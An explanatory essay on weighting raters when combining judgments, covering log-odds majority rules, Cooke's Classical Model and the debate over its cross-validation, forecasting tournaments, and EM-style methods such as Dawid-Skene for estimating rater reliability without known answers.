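Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman reached it independently in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). Shapley and Grofman later learned that engineers already knew the mathematics from pattern recognition. Berend and Kontorovich note in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) that the "naive Bayes" classifier in machine learning uses the same rule.

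The weights rise much faster than competence. A rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.405, one who is right 90% of the time has 2.197, and one who is right 99% of the time has 4.595. It takes six agreeing raters at 60% to outvote one at 90%.

Shapley and Grofman work through a panel of five, which we can think of as two experts with a competence of 0.9 and three novices with 0.6. The experts' weights add up to 4.39 and the novices' to 1.22, so the experts win whenever they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel out and the majority of the novices decides. The experts are both right 81% of the time. They disagree 18% of the time, and then the novices' majority is right 64.8% of the time. The weighted majority is therefore right in

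$$0.81 + 0.18 \times 0.648 \approx 92.7\%$$

of cases. One expert alone is right 90% of the time, and the simple majority of all five 87.7%.

The simple majority does worse than a single expert because the three novices can outvote two experts who agree. They outvote experts who are both right in 5.2% of cases, and experts who are both wrong in only 0.2%. Under log-odds weights the novices still help, since without them the panel would have to toss a coin whenever the experts disagreed.

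The weights don't need to be exact, because weights of 26% for each expert and 16% for each novice produce the same decision as the exact weights for every pattern of votes. *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) lists only seven different weighted rules for a panel of five, if we ignore the order of the raters. In this example, the same rule remains best as long as the two experts are equally competent and right at least 65% of the time. So the requirement to know each rater's competence is less demanding than it looks, at least in small panels.

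With more than two possible answers, the weights change slightly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which combines the answers of language models, assumes that a rater who is wrong picks each of the wrong answers equally often. With $K$ possible answers, the weight is $\ln\big((K-1)\,p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$. A rater who is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight on a question with four answers, because random guessing would give the right answer only 25% of the time.

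### When a simple majority or one expert is best

Raters with equal competence have equal log-odds, so the simple majority is the best rule for them. It is also the best rule when their competences differ, as long as the weights of any majority add up to more than the weights of the remaining minority. With three raters, the two weakest together must outweigh the strongest.

In an example from Shapley and Grofman, three raters with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 get weights of 0.201, 0.405 and 0.847. The strongest rater outweighs the other two combined, so the best rule is to follow that rater alone. This is right 70% of the time, against 67.3% for a simple majority. In their second example, the weakest rater improves from 0.55 to 0.65. The other two together then outweigh the strongest, and the simple majority becomes the best rule, right 71.9% of the time.

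Whether following the best rater or taking a simple majority is more often optimal depends on how competence varies. *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (1998) draws the raters' skills at random from an exponential distribution, so low skill is common and high skill is rare. Under this assumption, following the best rater is far more likely to be optimal than a simple majority, especially in large groups. The result might not apply to a panel whose members all passed the same exam, because their skills would be more uniform.

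The gain from weighting also depends on how much the raters differ. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of language models as judges, shows that for raters slightly better than chance, log-odds weights improve a standard bound on the error rate more when the variance of the raters' competences is larger. For example, if half of 100 independent raters guess and the other half are right 60% of the time, the simple majority is wrong about 16% of the time, and the weighted majority, which ignores the guessers, is wrong about 8% of the time.

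### Raters who are worse than chance

A rater's log-odds weight is zero if the rater is right half the time and negative if the rater is right less often. A rater who is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.386, the negative of the weight for a rater who is right 80% of the time. The best rule counts the first rater's yes as a no, and that vote is as useful as the second rater's.

A simple majority can't make use of such a rater. Grofman and colleagues take two voters with a competence of 0.8 and a third who is always wrong. When all three agree, they are certain to be wrong. The best rule is to do the opposite of what the third voter says. This negative weight comes from the rater's own record, unlike Ben's, which came from the overlap between his errors and Ana's.

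### When the two answers differ, or the raters aren't independent

The derivation assumed that the two answers are symmetric. According to Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, this means that both answers are equally likely beforehand, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a rater is equally competent whichever answer is correct.

The first two assumptions are easy to drop. The sum can start from the log-odds of yes before the vote instead of from zero. If only 10% of reviews are fake, it starts at −2.197, which has the same effect as adding an expert with a competence of 0.9 who always votes "not fake". If wrongly deleting a genuine review is nine times as bad as leaving a fake one up, the site should delete a review only when the sum exceeds 2.197 instead of zero. Neither change affects the raters' own weights.

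If raters are better at recognizing one answer than the other, each needs two weights, one for a yes and one for a no. *Split the Labor* (2026) considers sources that assert a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. An assertion then adds ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, to the log-odds, and silence adds ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. If the claim had a 20% chance of being true beforehand, the probability rises to about 84% when both of two sources assert it, but only to 39% when two of three do, although a majority is in favor.

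Dependence between raters is harder to deal with. Three raters with a competence of 0.7 who always vote alike should count as one rater with a weight of 0.847. If the site treats them as independent, their combined weight is 2.54, and they outvote an expert who is right 90% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the raters into blocs that are independent of one another, finding the best rule within each bloc, and giving each bloc one weight based on how often its rule is right.

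Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The significance of independent decisions in uncertain dichotomous choice situations*, conclude that independent voting is never worse than any pattern of interdependence. This makes sense if voters who could have judged independently copy one another instead, since copying can only lose information, but it can't be true of every statistical dependence between votes.

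Shapley and Grofman's counterexample has three raters, one of whom is sure to be wrong, though nobody knows which. Each of the other two is right 90% of the time. A rater picked at random is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a majority of three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time. If all three agree, they must be wrong. The best rule follows a two-to-one majority and rejects a unanimous vote, and it is right 82% of the time. No set of weights, even negative ones, can reproduce that rule.

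## How well do weights earned on questions with known answers work?

The best weights depend on each rater's reliability, which the organizer of a panel can measure by adding check questions whose answers are known or soon will be. The organizer then gives more weight to the people who do well on them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of this kind, the Classical Model, in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne diseases and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. A panel typically has between 4 and 21 experts and about ten check questions from their field.

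### From ranges to weights

Experts in the Classical Model give three numbers for each quantity, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. For example, a check question for a panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.

The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's percentages are right, then over many questions the truth falls into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. As Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, the analyst compares these expected shares $p_k$ with the actual shares $s_k$ over $N$ check questions:

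$$D = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that someone whose percentages were right would get a $D$ at least this large by chance. This probability comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means the expert's percentages are very unlikely to be right.

Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest scale that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If interval $k$ covers a share $r_k$ of that scale, the score is $\sum p_k \ln(p_k/r_k)$, averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 35, 50 and 65 scores 0.79. Halving the width of a range adds about 0.6.

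The weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness, except that experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl answer ten check questions, their misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and the cut-off is 0.05:

| Expert | Truth outside the range | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 73% |
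| Ben | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 27% |
| Carl | 6 of 10 | 0.0018 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0% |

Carl's ranges are the narrowest, but Ana's accuracy is about 300 times his. Across the 33 real panels in one data set, the best expert's accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, while informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel. Accuracy therefore determines most of the weight, and informativeness mainly separates experts who are about equally accurate.

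The cut-off is there to encourage honesty, because with it experts get the best expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't fix the level of the cut-off, according to *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022). Analysts often choose the level that gives the combined panel the best score on the check questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

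Finally, the analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions rather than their middle numbers. For the ground beef question, the 48 experts' middle numbers averaged 533, but the middle of the combined distribution was close to 200 with either performance weights or equal weights.

### Tests on held-out questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to Asian carp in Lake Erie. They scored each combined panel as they would a single expert, by multiplying its accuracy by its informativeness. On the questions that set the weights, the weighted panel scored higher than the equally weighted panel in all but one study, and its score was typically 3.36 times as high. This test is easy to pass, because the analyst had chosen the cut-off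 to maximize the score on those same questions.

It would be better to score the panels on the questions they were set up to answer, but those answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the check questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. For a panel with ten check questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose the two test questions. The weighted panel scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result at least this good would happen about one time in a thousand. However, the typical ratio of the scores fell to 1.44.

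The weights work only if they are based on enough check questions. When Colson and Cooke set the weights using only 20% to 40% of the questions, the weighted panel did better in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could easily be luck. A simulation in Cooke (2013), *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, shows why. It compares a perfectly calibrated expert with one who is so overconfident that the truth falls outside their 90% ranges 40% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher accuracy score 24% of the time with five check questions and 14% with ten.

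*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels with 530 experts, and the weighted panel did better in 42. But the weights were unstable. A panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 check questions, which gave 560 ways to choose the 13 questions that set the weights. Eight experts got some weight under at least one of these choices, and seven of the eight had a weight of 0 under some choices and 100% under others. Cooke and colleagues say that such a test supports the method, not any particular set of weights.

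### Accuracy or informativeness?

On held-out questions, the weighted panels were less accurate than the equally weighted ones. In the 33 studies, their accuracy score was about 75% as high when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights. In the 49 studies, it averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated panel would average about 0.5, so equal weights did about as well as possible. But the weighted panels were about twice as informative, and 0.75 × 2 is 1.5, close to the typical ratio of 1.44. Their advantage on held-out questions therefore comes entirely from their narrower ranges.

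Equal weights make the ranges wide because they keep every expert's opinion. If one expert says a quantity is between 0 and 1 and another says it is between 10 and 11, the combined distribution stretches from 0 to 11. A range that wide is little help to an engineer deciding how high to build a dike, but a narrow range that leaves out the truth could get people killed.

Multiplying the two scores means that doubling informativeness makes up for halving the accuracy score, a trade-off an engineer need not accept. The product also favors narrow ranges when there are few test questions, because two questions can barely detect overconfidence, while the width of a range can be measured directly. In Cooke's simulation, a panel whose 90% ranges miss the truth 20% of the time has an average accuracy score of 0.41 on five questions, against 0.50 for a perfectly calibrated panel. The overconfident panel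 would have the higher product if it were about a quarter more informative. A weak test hides differences in accuracy but not in informativeness, even though it affects both panels equally, as Colson and Cooke argue.

*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compares five measures of accuracy on 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies. Four of them favor performance weights over equal weights, so the advantage of weighted panels doesn't seem to come from the chi-square test in Cooke's accuracy score. The exception is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards distributions that put most of their probability close to the truth. Cooke dislikes CRPS because forecasters can make up for missing the truth by giving narrow ranges. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who always says "between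 0 and 0.7" and one who always says "between 0.3 and 0.7" get the same average CRPS, although the truth falls outside the range 30% of the time for the first and 60% for the second.

Cooke has a similar objection to scoring each forecast separately and adding up the scores. Two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of the days. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The quadratic score, a standard scoring rule, gives the second forecaster a higher score than the first, 0.835 against 0.665. Cooke considers this absurd, since the second forecaster's percentages are badly wrong. But people who took an umbrella whenever the forecast was above 50% would never get wet with the second forecaster and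 often would with the first. The quadratic score rewards telling rainy days from dry ones, which Cooke's accuracy score does not measure.

The middle of a combined distribution can serve as a single best estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared these estimates with the truth on 570 check questions, using the average of the experts' middle numbers as the benchmark. The benchmark's error was typically 1.65 times that of the weighted panel and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted panel. (The paper calls these reductions in error of 65% and 46%, but they are reductions of 39% and 32%.) Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 gives 1.13, so weighting reduced the typical error by only about 11% compared with an equal-weight combination of the same distributions. Most of the gain over the benchmark came from asking experts for ranges and combining the distributions. These figures also include the questions that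 set the weights, so the 11% would be smaller on new questions.

### The argument over the tests

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether the weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. Clemen removed one check question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and had the weighted panel predict the missing answer. The weighted panel beat the equally weighted panel in 9 of 14 studies. If each panel were equally likely to win a study, the weighted panel would do at least this well 21% of the time.

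In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke confirmed the numbers for half of these studies but objected to the method. He split the check questions of 13 panels into halves and used each half to set the weights for the other. The weighted panel won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which has a probability of 0.0012 by luck alone. But the 26 comparisons came from only 13 panels, and both halves of a panel have the same experts. Weighting won both comparisons in nine panels, lost both in two and split two. Leaving out the two splits, the probability of doing this well by luck is about 3%, so the evidence is decent but much weaker than a probability of 0.0012 would imply.

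Cooke objects that removing one question at a time lowers the weight of whoever answered that question well. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80%, and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the panel's combined probability of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the expert who favors heads has a better record on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the other's weight. The panel's probability of heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail it has to predict. The same thing happens with every toss. Over ten tosses, the weighted panel looks about 100 times worse than the equally weighted one, although the two are identical when the weights are based on all ten tosses.

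The example is right, but the weighted panel looks worst on a record of five heads and five tails. If we average over all the records a fair coin could produce, removing one toss at a time correctly measures how well weights from nine tosses predict a tenth. Those weights are worse than equal weights, because they always favor one expert by luck. The objection is stronger against tests of the Classical Model itself, because its accuracy score is computed from all the answers together, not averaged over questions. When questions are removed one at a time, each of those answers comes from a differently weighted panel.

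Other researchers got mixed results with the same method. Lin and Cheng found in 2008 that weighting was significantly better than equal weights in 28 studies. Their 2009 paper, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, covered 40 studies and found no clear advantage, although both kinds of panel beat the best single expert. They doubted that check questions were worth the effort. Cooke points out that some of their scores differ a lot from those in the original studies, possibly because of errors in the code. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani then tried every possible split of the check questions in 62 studies, and the weighted panel did better in 45.

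Most of the tests favor weighting, but most of the favorable ones come from Cooke or people who have worked with Cooke, and they use the product score. The data are public, so a skeptic can rerun the tests with another score.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued more generally for equal weights. They said unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because reliable and valid measures of expertise are hard to find. Cooke objected, in a reply with the same title, that their evaluation had ignored the public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the matter.

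Experts in the public data differ by more than luck would explain. Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of their 49 panels 1,000 times by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the panel's members. If the experts were equally good, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions, whereas luck would produce only two or three such panels. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

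Their conclusion that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights doesn't follow. Experts may differ in lasting ways even if ten questions are too few to find out who is better, and then the weights would mostly add estimation error. The scrambling also doesn't answer Bolger and Rowe. Like the held-out tests, it shows that experts who do well on some check questions tend to do well on others. Whether they also do better on the questions the panel is for, such as how much the ice sheets will melt by 2100, depends on how closely the check questions resemble those questions.

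Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, tried the method on 58 people who had forecast 13 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. They found that weights can improve a group's judgments, but that this cannot be guaranteed in advance. They think check questions are mainly useful for showing which way of combining judgments is best for a given panel, even if that is equal weighting.

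### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events such as elections. The organizers learn the answers within weeks or months, so every question eventually becomes a check question. This lets the organizers base the weights on many more answers than a panel's ten, update the weights as results come in, and test them on the questions they care about.

A simple approach is to weight people by their own past scores. Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead ask how much worse the group's average would have been without each person. Suppose that two events both happen. Ana and Ben each gave them probabilities of 90% and 50%, and Carl gave them 40% and 90%. A common penalty is the squared distance from the truth, so a forecast of 90% for something that happens costs 0.01. Averaged over the two events,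 the results are:

| Forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Ana or Ben alone | 0.130 |
| Carl alone | 0.185 |
| Average of all three | 0.103 |
| Average without Carl | 0.130 |
| Average without Ana | 0.106 |

Carl is the worst forecaster of the three, but removing him worsens the group's forecasts the most. His contribution is 0.130 − 0.103 = 0.027, while Ana's is only 0.003, because Ben makes the same errors and can replace her. Contribution weights therefore account for shared errors, unlike the Classical Model's scores for individual experts. People with negative contributions get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

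In this tiny example, the rule gives Carl too much weight, about 80% when the best weight for him is 37%, which raises the group's penalty to 0.141. A contribution measures what happens when someone leaves an equally weighted group, and that isn't the same as the best weight. The problem should be smaller in a large crowd, where nobody has such a large share. Budescu and Chen tested the rule with 1,233 forecasters on almost 200 current events, and it beat both equal weights and weights based on people's own scores.

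The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, won a multi-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Its algorithms gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often, and less weight to old forecasts. They then moved the average away from 50%. If three people with different evidence each say 70%, and the event was a toss-up beforehand, adding their log-odds gives 93%, so an average of 70% is too low. The adjustment should be smaller when the forecasters share more of their evidence.

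The project also selected its most accurate participants, the "superforecasters", from a pool of more than 3,000. Colson and Cooke note that this amounts to giving the other 98% no weight, and take it as support for performance weights in general. The support is limited because the project also put the superforecasters into teams with one another, so their later success wasn't due only to selection. A panel on ice sheets also can't wait for a few hundred answers before deciding whom to trust.

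## How can reliability be estimated when no right answers are known?

Most ratings have no check questions, because nobody will ever learn exactly how good a restaurant was or whether a particular review was fake. A site can instead check the raters against one another. It estimates the right answers from the ratings, scores each rater against those estimates, gives the better scorers more weight, and estimates the answers again. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

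The procedure is circular, because it scores raters against answers estimated from their own ratings. It can still work, because raters who are often right also agree with one another more often than they would by chance.

### What agreement reveals

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl decide whether reviews are fake. Their errors are independent, and each of them is equally accurate on fake and genuine reviews. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $p_A$ is Ana's competence and $s_A = 2p_A - 1$, so that $s_A$ is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right, then

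$$2 \times (\text{share of reviews on which Ana and Ben agree}) - 1 = s_A s_B$$

The same holds for the other two pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. If Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the reviews, Ana and Carl on 66%, and Ben and Carl on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that include Ana and dividing by the third gives $s_A^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. So $s_A$ is 0.8, and Ana is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing which reviews were fake, gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Carl.

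Each rater's reliability can't be estimated from the agreement between only two raters, because that gives one equation with two unknowns. Even with three, the calculation requires independent raters and enough reviews to measure their agreement well.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

The standard method for questions with a few possible answers comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes, without access to the patients' true responses.

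In their model, each rater has a table of error rates. For each possible true answer, the table lists how often the rater gives each of the possible answers. The algorithm then works like this:

1. Start with a rough probability for each item's answer, such as the share of raters who chose it.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were the truth, and fill in each rater's table and the overall frequency of each answer.
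3. Use Bayes' rule with these tables to calculate new probabilities for each item's answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Statisticians call this an EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm. No round makes the observed ratings less probable under the model, so the procedure moves toward the error rates that explain the ratings best. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure", though it can stop at error rates that fit better than any similar ones but aren't the best overall.

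Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, study a simpler version for yes-or-no questions, in which each rater has a single competence $p_i$ instead of a table. If $y_j$ is the current probability that the answer to item $j$ is yes, step 2 becomes

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j:\ i \text{ said yes}} y_j + \sum_{j:\ i \text{ said no}} (1-y_j)\right)$$

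for a rater who answered $N$ items. Step 3 is the log-odds vote that is best when competence is known, with the estimated competences in place of the real ones.

The ratings fit two opposite solutions equally well. If every estimated answer is reversed and every rater's chance of being right is swapped with their chance of being wrong, so that a competence of 80% becomes 20%, the ratings are exactly as probable as before. Gao and Zhou choose the solution in which the average competence is above one half. This assumes that raters are right more often than wrong, which can't be confirmed from the ratings.

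They also prove that the method's error rate shrinks exponentially as the number of raters grows, provided that the raters are independent, every rater rates every item, and there are many more items than raters. Taken literally, the last condition requires about 650 items for ten raters.

### One round by hand

Ana, Ben and Carl now judge five reviews, marking each one 1 for fake or 0 for genuine. The majority's answers are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. We add one right and one wrong answer to each person's record so that having so few reviews doesn't produce extreme results.

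| Rater | Answers | Matches with the majority | Estimated competence | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 4 of 5 | 5/7 | 0.916 |
| Ben | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5 of 5 | 6/7 | 1.792 |
| Carl | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | 0.288 |

Ben's weight is greater than Ana's and Carl's combined weight of 1.204, so after one round on five reviews he decides every weighted vote. If Ana and Carl both call a sixth review fake and Ben calls it genuine, the result is genuine. The next round scores the raters against these results, so Ben gets another perfect score.

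Ben got his weight of 1.792 only by siding with the majority every time. On the fifth review, he was in the majority only because Carl, the least reliable of the three by this measure, agreed with him. If Carl had called that review fake, as Ana did, Ana and Ben would have swapped records and weights.

The scores are also too high, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If three raters vote by flipping coins, each will match the majority 75% of the time.

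Without the added answers, Ben's estimated competence would be 5 out of 5 and his weight infinite. Gao and Zhou point out that an estimate of exactly 0 or 1 can never change, even if it is a poor one. They prevent this by keeping every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm is more cautious than this hand calculation because it keeps probabilities instead of settling each answer. After the first round, the fifth review has a 24% chance of being fake, so Ana gets some credit for saying so. If we continue with probabilities until nothing changes, and keep the two added answers, Ana and Ben both end up at 69% and Carl at exactly 50%, which gives him no weight. The fifth review is then a toss-up. This result reflects the uncertainty better than letting Ben decide every answer, but the algorithm still ignores one of three raters on the basis of five reviews.

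Five reviews are too few to say anything about these three. The agreement rates are 80% for Ana and Ben, 40% for Ana and Carl, and 60% for Ben and Carl. Putting these rates into the earlier formula gives $s_A^2 = -0.6$, but no real number has a negative square.

### Iterative filtering for numerical ratings

When the ratings are numbers, a site can measure how far each rater's ratings are from the current scores instead of counting matches. De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, start by giving everyone the same weight and averaging the ratings of each item. They then calculate each rater's divergence $d_i$, the average squared distance between the rater's ratings and the items' scores. The rater's trust is $c - d_i$, where the site chooses the constant $c$. In the next round, a rater's weight for an item is their trust divided by the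 total trust of everyone who rated that item.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl give one film 4, 4 and 1 stars and another film 2, 3 and 4. Both films average 3 stars. The divergences are 1 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 2.5 for Carl. If $c$ is 6, their trusts are 5, 5.5 and 3.5, and Carl's share of the weight falls from a third to a quarter. The new weights change the films' scores to 3.25 and 2.89, which are even further from Carl's ratings. When the process settles, he has 13.5% of the weight and the films score about 3.6 and 2.7.

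A larger $c$ makes the differences between raters matter less, and a very large $c$ gives the simple average. De Kerchove and Van Dooren prove that their procedure always reaches the same scores for a given $c$, as long as $c$ is large enough that no trust value becomes negative.

Other formulas don't have this property. An earlier method uses one divided by the divergence as the trust. A rater who matches the scores exactly then gets infinite weight, so the ratings of anyone who has rated every item are a possible final result. The result depends on where the method starts. De Kerchove and Van Dooren suggest that several solutions could even be useful, for example if they reflect two opposing trends of opinion.

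They tested their method on 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. When they added 237 raters who gave random scores, the films' scores moved 30% less in total than under a simple average. When they instead added 237 spammers who gave 1 star to everything except one favorite film, the scores moved 58% less. A single round separated the fake raters from the real ones poorly, so the method needed several.

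This is good evidence that the method resists careless and crude raters, but not that its scores are accurate. The test compares each method's scores with its own earlier scores, so a method that always gave every film 3 stars would pass perfectly.

### Graded scores and a survey of X-ray sources

Distance from the group also penalizes raters who are lenient or use a narrow part of the scale, though neither habit makes a rater unreliable. The one-factor model avoids this by fitting a level $b_i$ and a slope $a_i$ for every rater, as in the earlier model of steep and flat raters, while also estimating the quality $q_j$ of every item. The one "factor" is this hidden quality, which explains why the raters' scores rise and fall together. If the raters' noise is independent, the correlation between two raters' scores is the product of each one's correlation with the quality. Three raters are again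 enough in principle to estimate each rater's correlation with the quality.

Van Der Ark, Mandel and colleagues (2026) used this model in *The Chandra Legacy Survey of the Central 4°×6° around Sgr A* to compare two ways of finding X-ray sources near the center of the Milky Way. Their own software and the standard catalog disagreed about which faint spots in the Chandra space telescope's images were real sources, and nobody knew the right answers. Ten astronomers therefore rated 100 candidates from 1 (very unlikely to be real) to 5 (very likely).

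The team fitted the model with an EM algorithm and weighted each astronomer by $a_i^2/\sigma_i^2$, the squared slope divided by the noise variance. The top astronomer got 25% of the weight, compared with 10% under equal weights. The average standard deviation of a candidate's ratings fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The team adopted the weighted mean as the more rigorous measure.

The spread of ratings measures how far raters are from one another, so a smaller spread doesn't show that the scores became more accurate. Moving weight toward raters who agree will usually shrink the spread, whoever is right. Suppose three people give a film 4 stars and two give it 2. With equal weights, the standard deviation is 0.98. If each of the three gets 30% of the weight and each of the two gets 5%, it falls to 0.6, whether the film deserves 4 stars or 2. Giving one person all the weight would reduce the spread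 to zero.

The same survey provides better evidence for the weights. The team had slipped ten of the candidates in twice, with the images turned around. The top-weighted astronomer gave almost the same ratings both times, with squared differences that added up to 2. The lowest-weighted astronomer's added up to 34, close to the 40 the team would expect from random ratings. This check doesn't depend on agreement with other raters and makes a strong case for ignoring the lowest-weighted astronomer's ratings, but it can't catch someone who makes the same mistake both times.

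The survey also included 15 simulated sources, and the astronomers' average rating was below 3 for only two of them, both faint and far from the center of the image. But all 15 simulations were of real sources, so an astronomer who rated everything 5 would have scored perfectly on them. They therefore don't measure how well an astronomer spots false sources.

The team weighted the raw ratings by $a_i^2/\sigma_i^2$, but in the model that is the right weight for ratings already divided by the slope. The right weight for raw ratings is $a_i/\sigma_i^2$, so astronomers with steep slopes got more influence than they should have under the model. The team also left the leniency $b_i$ in the scores. As all ten astronomers rated every candidate, this doesn't change the ranking, but it does affect which candidates score above 3, the team's threshold for "likely real". By that threshold, 97% of the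 sources that the new software classified as true were likely real, against 67% for the standard catalog. Better weights probably wouldn't reverse such a large gap.

### Star ratings as ordered categories

The one-factor model treats ratings as if they could take any value, while most raters have to choose a whole number of stars. The graded-response model, which psychologists developed for tests, describes the probability of each choice instead. In the AGORA method for combining language models' ratings, Ahn uses it in this form:

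$$P(\text{rating of at least } k) = \sigma(\alpha_i q_j - \beta_{ik})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not the standard deviation, and it turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope $\alpha_i$ measures the rater's reliability, and the thresholds $\beta_{ik}$ describe how the rater uses the scale, with low thresholds for a lenient rater.

A rater with a slope of 2 and a threshold of 2 for giving at least 4 stars does so 12%, 50% and 88% of the time for items of quality 0, 1 and 2. A second rater, with a slope of 0.2 and a threshold of 0, does so 50%, 55% and 60% of the time, so a 4 from the first rater is much stronger evidence of an item's quality.

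In this model, a rater's influence on an item's score is roughly proportional to $\alpha_i^2$, the square of the rater's slope, so halving the slope cuts the influence to a quarter. The influence also depends on the item. A strict rater who gives 1 star to everything except masterpieces provides little information about ordinary films, so the model gives those ratings little weight.

### Do estimated weights beat a simple vote?

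Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, have raters compare items in pairs, so that differences in leniency drop out. Their procedure alternates between updating the items' scores and updating each rater's precision. They prove that, with unlimited data and independent raters who differ in precision, the resulting scores have a smaller variance than scores from a model that treats all raters alike.

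*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared nine existing methods with majority voting on 19 sets of labels from online workers, who judged such things as the breed of a dog or the mood of a tweet. All but three of the sets had at least five labels per item. The paper states that most methods do worse than majority voting in that situation, but in its averages most of them do slightly better. Majority voting was right on 82.0% of the items and Dawid and Skene's method on 83.1%, and seven of the nine methods beat majority voting by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Only one method's lead was statistically significant at the 5% level. In this comparison, estimated weights gave a small gain on average, but not a reliable one on any particular data set.

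The methods that estimate a table of error rates for each worker did well where workers treated the answers very differently, as in judging whether a photo contained a duck, but badly where there was too little data to fill the tables. In one dataset, 461 workers gave an average of 3.7 labels each, but with five possible answers, each worker's table had 25 cells.

Li and colleagues' own method gives workers nearly equal weights at first. It adds, say, 15 imaginary items to each worker's record, with an error rate estimated from how much the workers disagree. Each worker's weight is the number of items divided by the number of errors, including the imaginary ones. For Ana, Ben and Carl, the imaginary record has 4 errors in 15 items. If we score them against the majority's answers as before, their weights are 20/5, 20/4 and 20/6, or 4, 5 and 3.3, so Ana and Carl together can still outvote Ben.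 The method averaged 83.5% across the 19 sets and was the only one to beat majority voting at the stricter 2.5% level.

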